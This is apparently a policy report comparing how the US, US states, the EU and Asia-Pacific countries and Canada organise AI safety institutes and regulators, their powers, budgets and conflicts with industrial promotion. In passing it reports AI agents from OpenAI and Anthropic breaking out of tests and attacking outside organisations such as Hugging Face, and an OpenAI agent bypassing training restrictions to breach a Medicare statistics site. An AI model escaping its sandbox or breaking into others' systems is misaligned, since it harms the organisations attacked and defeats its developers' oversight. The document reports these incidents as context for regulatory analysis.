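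The bill would leave the centre in NIST for now, but it calls for a study of whether to move the centre to another Commerce office or make it a standalone agency within the department, and whether it needs more authority and money. A basis in law would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and might help it recruit. It would not necessarily have prevented the problems of 2026. A president could still remove the director or withhold reports unless the final law protected the director's post and required publication.

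Obernolte has also drafted the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and authorise $100 million for it. The centre would license and oversee independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that audit models, but would have little direct power over developers. A frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats thought was too broad. The draft had not been introduced when Transformer described it, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

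### Energy, State, War or Commerce

Some members of the science committee have discussed a bigger move, to the Department of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). They argue mainly that the Commerce Department's duty to create growth could conflict with safety. Energy has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, State has expertise in diplomacy, and War has expertise in military uses of AI.

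The Department of Energy looks like the strongest candidate because it has the powerful computers and weapons expertise that testers need. But it also promotes the use of AI. Giella notes that it recently announced awards under the Genesis Mission, its effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Moving the centre there would put it under another department that promotes AI, though probably one with better laboratories. The Department of War poses an added difficulty because it is in a legal dispute with Anthropic, one of the developers whose voluntary cooperation the centre needs most. The State Department has useful contacts with foreign institutes, but the centre would have to get its technical support elsewhere.

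There is a good case for keeping the centre in NIST. Transformer reports that it already has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. It has working agreements with the main developers, and it can test in classified settings without belonging to a security agency. A move could disrupt all this. Another department might not have protected the centre in 2026 either, since the White House removed Burns and led the decisions about Anthropic. Moving the centre out of Commerce would deal with the conflict between growth and safety, but a president could still put pressure on its new department.

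### California and New York

Neither federal bill had become law when California's SB 53, one of the first state laws on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

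New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that they change it, and the amendments became law in March 2026. They removed the prohibition, brought the text closer to California's law and created an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

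| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Goes to court | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

In both states, one body receives reports and another punishes violations. California's emergency office also receives summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, and it can pass incident reports to the federal government. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to report. Separating these roles may make companies a little more open with the emergency office,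 but they must still assume that their reports could end up in court.

New York's office will be closer to a conventional regulator. It can write rules and charge large developers fees to cover its costs, so it may be able to hire specialists without having to seek funding every year. The choice of a financial regulator makes some sense because the department already supervises banks' cyber-security and is used to receiving reports of attacks within 72 hours.

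Neither law requires the state to test models, so the states depend on what developers notice and disclose. California's definition of an incident, as enacted, is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can also count if a model uses it against its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries, so it is doubtful whether SB 53 required a report. That may be one reason California's attorney general based his November suit on older consumer-protection and nuisance laws.

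The federal government may override these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Great American AI Act could pre-empt many of them. SB 53 also allows California's emergency office to let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. No such rule exists yet, and CAISSI has no power to write one.

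## The European Union: one office that promotes, supervises and enforces

The European AI Office can order a company to withdraw a frontier model from the market, a power that neither AISI nor CAISI has. It also supports AI research and encourages European firms to use AI. The Office is part of the European Commission, so one institution promotes AI, supervises it and enforces the rules.

The AI Office has no legal existence separate from the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, any reference to the Office means the Commission, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act aims both to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU wrote both aims into the law that the Office enforces, whereas Britain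 and the United States combined promotion with testing by executive decision, which a later government can reverse.

### Six units and about 140 people

The Office opened in June 2024 and has six units, which data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists.

| Unit | Main work | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Investigations, sanctions and consistent application of the AI Act | Enforcement |
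| AI Safety | Identifying the risks of advanced models and developing tests for them | Catastrophic-risk evaluation |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Research funding and GenAI4EU, which helps put European models into new products | Promotion |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | AI strategy, adoption and support for start-ups | Promotion |
| AI for Societal Good | Projects in fields such as weather forecasting | Promotion |
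| AI in Health and Life Sciences | Medical uses of AI | Promotion |

Four of the six units therefore mainly promote AI. In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Office, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber-security. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for late July.

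On either count, the safety unit has less than half as many people as AISI has technical staff, and AISI doesn't have to build legal cases. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted well over 100 responsibilities for the Office as a whole. Two rounds of hiring had brought in 27 "technology specialists". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In July 2026 EU legislators added a promise of "adequate resources" to the AI Act, but gave no figure and made it subject to the normal budget process.

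### Who supervises what

The AI Act treats models and products differently. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, can perform many kinds of task. A product built on a model, such as ChatGPT, is an "AI system". The Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

Some of these models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They are at least as capable as the most advanced models, and their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society could spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

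Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples of these risks, including nuclear, chemical and biological disasters, cyber-attacks, AI escaping human control, the manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights. Because fundamental rights are included, the safety unit covers more than catastrophic risk. A model that discriminated on a huge scale could be a systemic risk under EU rules, whereas Kyle told AISI not to focus on bias.

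National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules, police most AI systems. Their hardest task will be policing "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets credit. If a French company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model and a French authority supervises the tool. If the tool rejects women unfairly, the country's equality body can also use discrimination law, and its data-protection authority can investigate how the tool handles applicants' data. These bodies keep their existing powers and can also obtain documents that companies produce under the AI Act, but they must ask the market surveillance authority for them, which may slow an investigation.

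Germany's arrangements resemble the Commission's on a smaller scale. The title of the government's bill for applying the Act refers to both market surveillance and the promotion of innovation. The bill gives the leading role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways, and also runs an advice desk for companies. The financial regulator, BaFin, would supervise AI in its own sector. France also has a national evaluator, INESIA, which brings together existing public bodies such as the cyber-security agency and has no regulatory powers.

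EU countries had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which national authority would act as their single contact point, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the Act, known as the digital omnibus. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

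| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
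| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission had wanted the delay to depend partly on when technical standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. Enforcement against the most powerful models began on time, while people treated unfairly by a recruitment tool must wait another 16 months for the Act's specific protections. They can still rely on anti-discrimination and data-protection law.

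Parliament and the member states added the ban on sexual images to the Commission's proposal, which came before the Grok scandal. The ban covers systems designed to make such images. It also covers general image generators if people can easily and repeatedly make such images with them and the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. Unlike the British duties that Ofcom enforces, the ban does not depend on whether anyone shares the image. It could therefore apply to the standalone Grok app, which Ofcom said it could not investigate for illegal images.

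The omnibus also moved work from national authorities to the AI Office. The original Act gave the Office a role in supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The Office is now solely responsible for these systems, including when two companies in the same corporate group make the model and the system. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and Grok. National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company makes both the model and the product, notably AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, finance and the courts.

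The new division applies to providers more than to their customers. If a German employer uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants, the AI Office supervises OpenAI, but a German authority still supervises the employer. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of breaking the rules can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act, and it could refuse even a well-documented case.

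Legislators said they centralised this work to make it more coherent and effective, and because the systems concerned have a wide reach. Centralisation makes sense for a small country that could not afford specialists to examine ChatGPT. But it also gives the Office more present-harm work, and the law reserves no staff for catastrophic risks.

The Commission is also responsible for checking high-risk systems before sale if they come under the Office and need outside assessment. It must delegate the tests to accredited bodies, which act on its behalf. The Office may also set up a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can develop and try out new products under supervision, with priority for small firms. The same Office could therefore help a start-up develop a product, oversee its approval and later investigate it.

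### What the Office can do to a model provider

Providers of general-purpose models had to follow the Act's rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines.

The Office would normally begin by requesting information, such as the technical documentation providers must keep and their own test results. If this information is not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. Anthropic could leave AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, but it could not lawfully refuse the Office's demand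 for access to a model on sale in the EU.

The Office can then order a provider to comply with the Act. It can also order the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern about it. In the gravest cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A recall would work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it would be much less effective against an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

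The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The Act's highest fine, for prohibited practices, is 7%, according to Transformer. A company could therefore be fined more for selling a nudification tool than for failing to address the risk that its model will help someone build a weapon.

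Outsiders can also start the process. The Commission has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a complaints tool for the public. A third channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), lets companies that build products on someone else's model report the model's provider. These companies may notice faults early, although some will hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

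### The powers in use

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the requests from experience in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cyber-security, safety and copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies, but dated them to 1 September.

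The Office called these "simple requests". Under the omnibus rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Office can fine it for a misleading answer. If the company refuses, the Office can issue a binding decision.

The EU soon faced a harder case when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

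In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office did so after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. The Commission has not announced any compulsory evaluation, recall or fine under the new powers.

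A formal case would face a serious legal difficulty because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider puts a model on the market. Both companies' models broke out during tests, so the companies could argue that this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission could answer that the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development as well as from sale. It could also rely on an exception for tests "in real world conditions", though legislators probably had planned trials in mind, not a model that escapes from a simulation. Much may depend on whether each model was already on the EU market when it was tested. If the companies are right, the Office could recall a model after release but would have little power over a dangerous one still in the laboratory.

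### Promoter and enforcer

The Commission also has an industrial programme to protect. It plans to support AI gigafactories, very large computing centres where companies could train frontier models in Europe. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund to help build them. A frontier model trained in one of these centres would almost certainly pass the 10²⁵ threshold, so the AI Office would supervise its developer. If the model proved dangerous, the Commission would have to decide whether to withdraw it, even though it would be one of the first successes of the Commission's own programme.

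The conflict could also make the Commission too harsh. Virkkunen's title is Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, a policy that aims partly to make Europe less dependent on American technology. OpenAI could claim that a large fine was meant to help its European competitors. The investigations in preparation concern two American companies, but this is not good evidence of bias, because those companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Office's treatment of a European developer after a comparable incident would be better evidence.

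The omnibus is the best evidence so far that economic aims affect protection. The institution responsible for enforcing the Act proposed delaying a large part of it, and the final text refers to a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". But an enforcer with no interest in growth might also have asked for a delay, for strong practical reasons. The technical standards and many national authorities were late, so without a delay companies would have had to follow rules without knowing how officials would interpret them.

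Supporters of a single office can reply that Europe has too few specialists to divide among several institutions, and that companies benefit from dealing with one authority instead of 27. Both points are sound, but they justify only part of the present arrangement. The engineers who evaluate a model can help the lawyers who enforce the rules, but neither group has much need to share an office with officials who award research grants. An independent EU agency could also give companies a single authority to deal with. Including promotion needs a different justification, such as the knowledge of European developers that the Office gains from funding them.

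The European Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X over Grok under the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). According to the explanatory text of the omnibus, officials may use information from a case under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies' rights of defence, but it weakens the argument for putting both powers in one institution.

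Companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase them. This review protects companies from overly severe enforcement, but it does little for the public if the Office decides not to investigate.

The scientific panel, made up of 60 experts who must be independent of AI providers, is a partial safeguard against such inaction. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", after which the Commission may demand information or evaluate the model. An alert would make it harder for officials to claim later that they had not been warned. But the Commission selects the panel's members and can decline to act on an alert. The panel also held its first meeting only shortly before enforcement began. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University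 of Oxford, whose duties include testing models and supporting "innovation and adoption".

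## Asia-Pacific countries and Canada: safety institutes attached to industry policy

The European Commission promotes AI and also has strong legal powers over the companies that build it. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Singapore and India have also put safety work close to the officials who promote AI, but the bodies doing that work mostly have much weaker powers. These governments tend to treat safety partly as a way to make people willing to use AI. China has no single safety institute and divides the work differently.

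| Country | Promotion | Present harms | Frontier-model risks | Known resources for frontier-model work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Strategy Headquarters; economy ministry | Privacy and consumer authorities | Institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 30 staff in late 2025, with plans to double |
| South Korea | Science ministry | Privacy and competition regulators; science ministry | Institute inside a state research laboratory; science ministry enforces | About 30 staff planned at its launch |
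| Australia | National AI Centre; industry department | Online safety, consumer, privacy and discrimination regulators | Institute inside the industry department | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Canada | Innovation department | Privacy, competition and human rights bodies | Institute inside the innovation department | C$50 million over five years |
| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | The same authority, with sector regulators | University research centre | S$50 million for the centre as a whole |
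| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics ministry | Electronics ministry; Data Protection Board | Network of universities | A small share of the Mission's budget |
| China | Planning and industry ministries | Internet regulator | Association of research bodies | No single budget |

### Japan

Japan's 2025 AI law has "promotion" in its title and sets no penalties. It took full effect on 1 September 2025 and created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes all ministers and is chaired by the prime minister. The headquarters prepares a national plan, and the Cabinet approved the first one that December. In an English version from July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) presents AI as an answer to a shrinking population, too little domestic investment and stagnant wages.

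The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) sorts the plan's measures into four groups: governance, which includes safety testing; faster adoption; a stronger domestic AI industry; and the use of AI to revive industries and regions. The government is also a large customer. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* describes a plan to give more than 100,000 officials access to a government AI platform called Gennai from about May 2026, and predicts that the platform's controls will become a model for private suppliers.

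If someone uses AI in a way that violates people's rights, the Japanese government can investigate and advise the company responsible. Companies are expected to cooperate under the law, but there is no fine for those that refuse. People harmed by an AI system therefore have to rely on older laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and defamation. The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces the privacy law, and MLex's *Japan's data privacy watchdog to see slight headcount, budget jumps* reported only small increases in its staff and budget for the financial year that began in April 2026.

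The push for growth also affects the law that this commission enforces. According to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, the draft of the December plan included a bill to help developers train models by letting companies acquire personal data without individual consent if they use it only to produce statistics. The draft also said it was crucial to dispel the public's concerns about crime and disinformation. A stronger safety institute might help with those concerns, but it could not restore the consent requirement.

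Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, two months after Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered its creation. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is under the economy ministry, runs examinations for computer engineers and advises companies on cyber-security. Japan's Cabinet Office describes the institute as a neutral public body and has named Akiko Murakami as its director. She was at the same time a senior executive of the insurance group Sompo, whose industry knows a good deal about measuring risk but also buys and uses AI.

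The institute works with 13 ministries and agencies, from defence to agriculture, and with five technical bodies, according to an organisation chart from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). These connections could help it find out how hospitals, farms and the police use AI, but a staff of about 30 cannot give each body much help. The Cabinet Office conceded that the institute had overwhelmingly less money and fewer staff than its British and American counterparts. The December plan called for the staff to double "immediately", according to The Legal Wire. That would bring the total to about 60, still well below AISI's technical staff alone. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that writes about AI policy, gives a longer-term target of 200.

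The institute has mainly produced guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A car maker or a hospital can use these guides without waiting for the government to test anything. The guides are less useful for finding out whether the next American model can hack into a power company. Under the December plan, the institute is to carry out more technical evaluations itself, but Japan's law does not require developers to hand over their models for evaluation.

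### South Korea

South Korea put promotion, present harms and frontier risks into one statute. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines 19 earlier bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Act includes incentives to attract foreign AI experts and requires foreign companies to appoint a Korean representative, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). A presidential council leads national strategy, while the Ministry of Science and ICT supports the industry, writes the detailed rules and enforces them.

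The rules cover three kinds of AI (Jie Ye-eun, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, The Korea Herald, 2026). Providers of generative AI must disclose its use. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, have further duties to protect the people affected. Developers of "high-performance" AI have safety duties. The ministry sets the threshold for high-performance AI at 10²⁶ computing operations during training, the same as California's and ten times Europe's. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of these systems may have to prepare a risk-management plan, protect users throughout each system's life and report the results to the ministry.

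The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry will not impose any fines before 22 January 2027. But the news site AlgeriaTech points out that the ministry can already inspect companies, demand data, order corrections and suspend a service that it considers a safety threat. A large developer could easily pay the fine, but a suspension would be a serious matter. The ministry wants Korean businesses to adopt AI, so it would probably suspend a service only in an extreme case.

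South Korea opened its safety institute in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory that also develops AI and licenses its inventions to companies. The safety institute's researchers can therefore consult colleagues who know how to build models, though some of those colleagues have an interest in the industry's success. The institute can report a worrying result to a ministry with legal power to act on it, whereas Britain's AISI has no such ministry to report to.

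The science ministry has a clearer conflict of interest than the institute. In August 2025 the ministry chose five Korean teams to develop national foundation models and helped them obtain chips and data. If one of these teams trains a model above the threshold, the ministry will have to regulate a project that it selected and subsidised. The European Commission may face the same problem with its gigafactories, but in South Korea the subsidised teams already exist.

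A separate regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, handles privacy. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the commission raised concerns about how it handled users' data. The commission acted under ordinary privacy law, almost a year before the Basic Act took effect. So the science ministry's interest in growth need not weaken enforcement in every field.

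Some critics want a clearer separation between the Act's two purposes. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, an American think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, approves of the Act's support for data, industrial clusters and adoption. But it argues that the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover ordinary tools and that companies must produce too much paperwork. It would rather have officials judge how a system performs. That would be a better test of danger than computing power, but it would require many more evaluators than South Korea has.

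### Australia: what the advocates asked for

In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Announcing the consultation, the Australian government (2024) argued that guidance would help businesses grow while managing the risks. In December 2025, under a new minister, Tim Ayres, the government stopped work on the guardrails. In *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, Johnson (2025) described this decision as giving business what it wanted.

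The Australian government had announced a safety institute a week earlier. Advocates of work on catastrophic risks welcomed it and immediately tried to influence its remit. Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at the University of Queensland, wanted it to focus on frontier AI and on harms that could be severe or catastrophic. He agreed that governments should address AI's other problems too, but not through this institute. Others stressed that it would need to hire scarce specialists and negotiate access to models. Hunter Jay, who runs an AI safety centre in Sydney, was glad of the announcement but doubted that the government understood the risks (Jay, in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*).

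According to the website Failure First, the think tank Good Ancestors surveyed 139 AI safety professionals in January 2026, and 77% recommended a budget of at least A$25 million a year for Australia's AI Safety Institute. People who work in a field usually want more money for it, so the survey is weak evidence of what the institute needs. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, proposed up to A$100 million a year. It argued that the money could make Australia a leader in a growing industry, so even supporters of safety work were using growth to make their case to the government.

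### Australia: what the government chose

The Australian government chose a broader remit and a smaller budget for its AI Safety Institute. The set-up plan, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, describes a technical body for monitoring, testing and sharing information on "emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms". The institute began work on 2 June 2026. Its website lists three goals: to analyse and test new models and applications, to support regulators, and to shape safe development in Australia's interests. It mainly monitors the capabilities of frontier models, but it also studies AI's effects on families, communities and businesses.

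The institute received A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million of it in the first. That leaves an average of A$8.8 million for each of the other three years, compared with about A$120 million a year for AISI, according to figures in Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. A$8.8 million would pay for fewer than 20 specialists at the American cost per specialist that IFP uses, with nothing left for computing. When the independent senator David Pocock questioned the budget, Ayres replied that the institute would grow stronger over time. Ayres also told senators that it would give advice and would not regulate.

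The National AI Centre is in the same department as the institute and promotes AI adoption. It turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses. This is a sensible use of a small institute's work, because a bank that would not read a technical paper on AI agents may well read a checklist. But the two bodies answer to the same minister, and a warning that discouraged businesses from using AI would make the centre's job harder. The institute's website lists promoting "responsible use of AI" among the government work it supports.

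Responsibility for present harms mostly stayed with existing regulators. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* calls for targeted laws where needed and makes every organisation that builds or uses AI responsible for the harms it causes. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has shown that older laws can be enforced against individuals. In September 2025, in a case the regulator brought, the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornographic images of women. Coordination is more difficult. Six ministers, whose responsibilities included communications, employment, justice and competition, put their names to the Australian government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

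The institute released its first publication in August 2026. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) reports that the department commissioned it from Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The publication offers a framework for managing the risks when one organisation's AI agents deal with agents belonging to customers, suppliers or strangers. This subject lies between present harms and catastrophic risks, since the same kind of failure could spoil an order or spread through a payment system. But a framework is not a test of whether a particular model is dangerous. The safety institute also lists several international tests that Australia has contributed to.

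By then ministers were describing the institute more ambitiously. In July Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, warned that models were already cheating and deceiving, and called the institute "a national testing capability". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, welcomed the change but asked for more ambition. Also in July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation on AI standards and an Office of AI in his department. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the government expected the law to be ready in early 2027.

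### Australia: the Medicare breach and the planned regulator

On 18 June 2026, 16 days after the institute opened, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent had bypassed restrictions during training and reached a section that held private files. OpenAI told the Australian government only in September, by emailing a general inbox that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The direct damage was minor, and the information the agent took has since become public. The three-month delay in reporting was the more important failure for the institute, which cannot study incidents it doesn't know about.

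On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator. Six standards would require frontier companies operating in the country to keep models secure throughout development and use, manage major risks, report cyber-security incidents, permit independent assessment, publish safety frameworks and respond to changing rules (So, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026). The reporting duty would include cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions (Associated Press, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The government has not yet said how large the penalties would be.

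The institute would stay in the industry department and carry out the assessments, while the regulator would punish companies that refused them (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). This would solve the access problem that AISI had in September, at least for models on sale in Australia, but not the staffing problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people to test the models, and how anyone would know they were capable of the job. On its original budget, the institute would struggle to assess more than a few frontier models a year in any depth.

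The EU, and later South Korea, already had legal duties for frontier developers when Albanese called Australia a "first mover". The Australian plan goes further by including a possible criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. A government review of the breach suggested the offence, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. But this recommendation asks agencies to consider the reform, so accepting it does not guarantee a new offence.

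The planned legislation is also part of a push for growth. It covers renewable energy for data centres and protection for copyright owners, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre near Sydney. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and named copyright licensing as the main obstacle to training models there. A company with expensive equipment in Sydney would find it harder to ignore an Australian order, but ministers would risk losing the investment if they gave one.

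### Canada

Canada's safety institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department responsible for industrial growth. The government's 2024 budget included C$2.4 billion for AI, with C$2 billion for computing capacity and C$50 million over five years, about 2% of the package, for the institute. The institute opened that November. It does part of its research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that has long funded AI scientists. These partnerships give it access to leading specialists without the cost of employing them all.

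Canada also tried to pass an AI law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have imposed duties on companies with "high-impact" systems, enforced by a senior official in the innovation department. Critics objected that the department would both promote and regulate AI. The bill died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister that May, shifted the emphasis from regulation toward adoption.

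Existing bodies therefore continued to handle present harms. In January 2026 the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the innovation department, widened an investigation of X to cover sexualised images that Grok had produced. The safety institute has no comparable power to investigate companies.

### Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority both promotes digital industries and regulates several of them. It helps companies adopt AI, publishes guidance on safe use and created AI Verify, a free toolkit for testing AI systems. It also includes the country's data-protection commission. This arrangement saves a small state money and gives companies one place to ask questions. But outsiders are unlikely to see when the authority has chosen promotion over enforcement, because it makes both decisions internally.

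Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in May 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and the National Research Foundation had already promised the centre S$50 million, which also funds work on privacy and other subjects. University researchers are freer than civil servants to publish awkward results, though they still depend on public money. The centre's researchers have specialised partly in testing models across languages and cultures, a practical concern in a country with four official languages.

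### India

The IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.2 billion. It belongs to the electronics ministry and pays for computing, start-ups, training and data. About 44% of the original budget was for computing, and 20.46 crore rupees, or 0.2%, was for "safe and trusted" AI.

India announced its safety institute in January 2025 as part of the Mission. It is a network of universities and other partners that carry out projects, coordinated by a small centre. The projects include tools to detect deepfakes, reduce bias and make models forget particular data. One project examines gender bias in language models that give farming advice. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 similarly favour evidence of risks in Indian conditions over categories borrowed from other countries.

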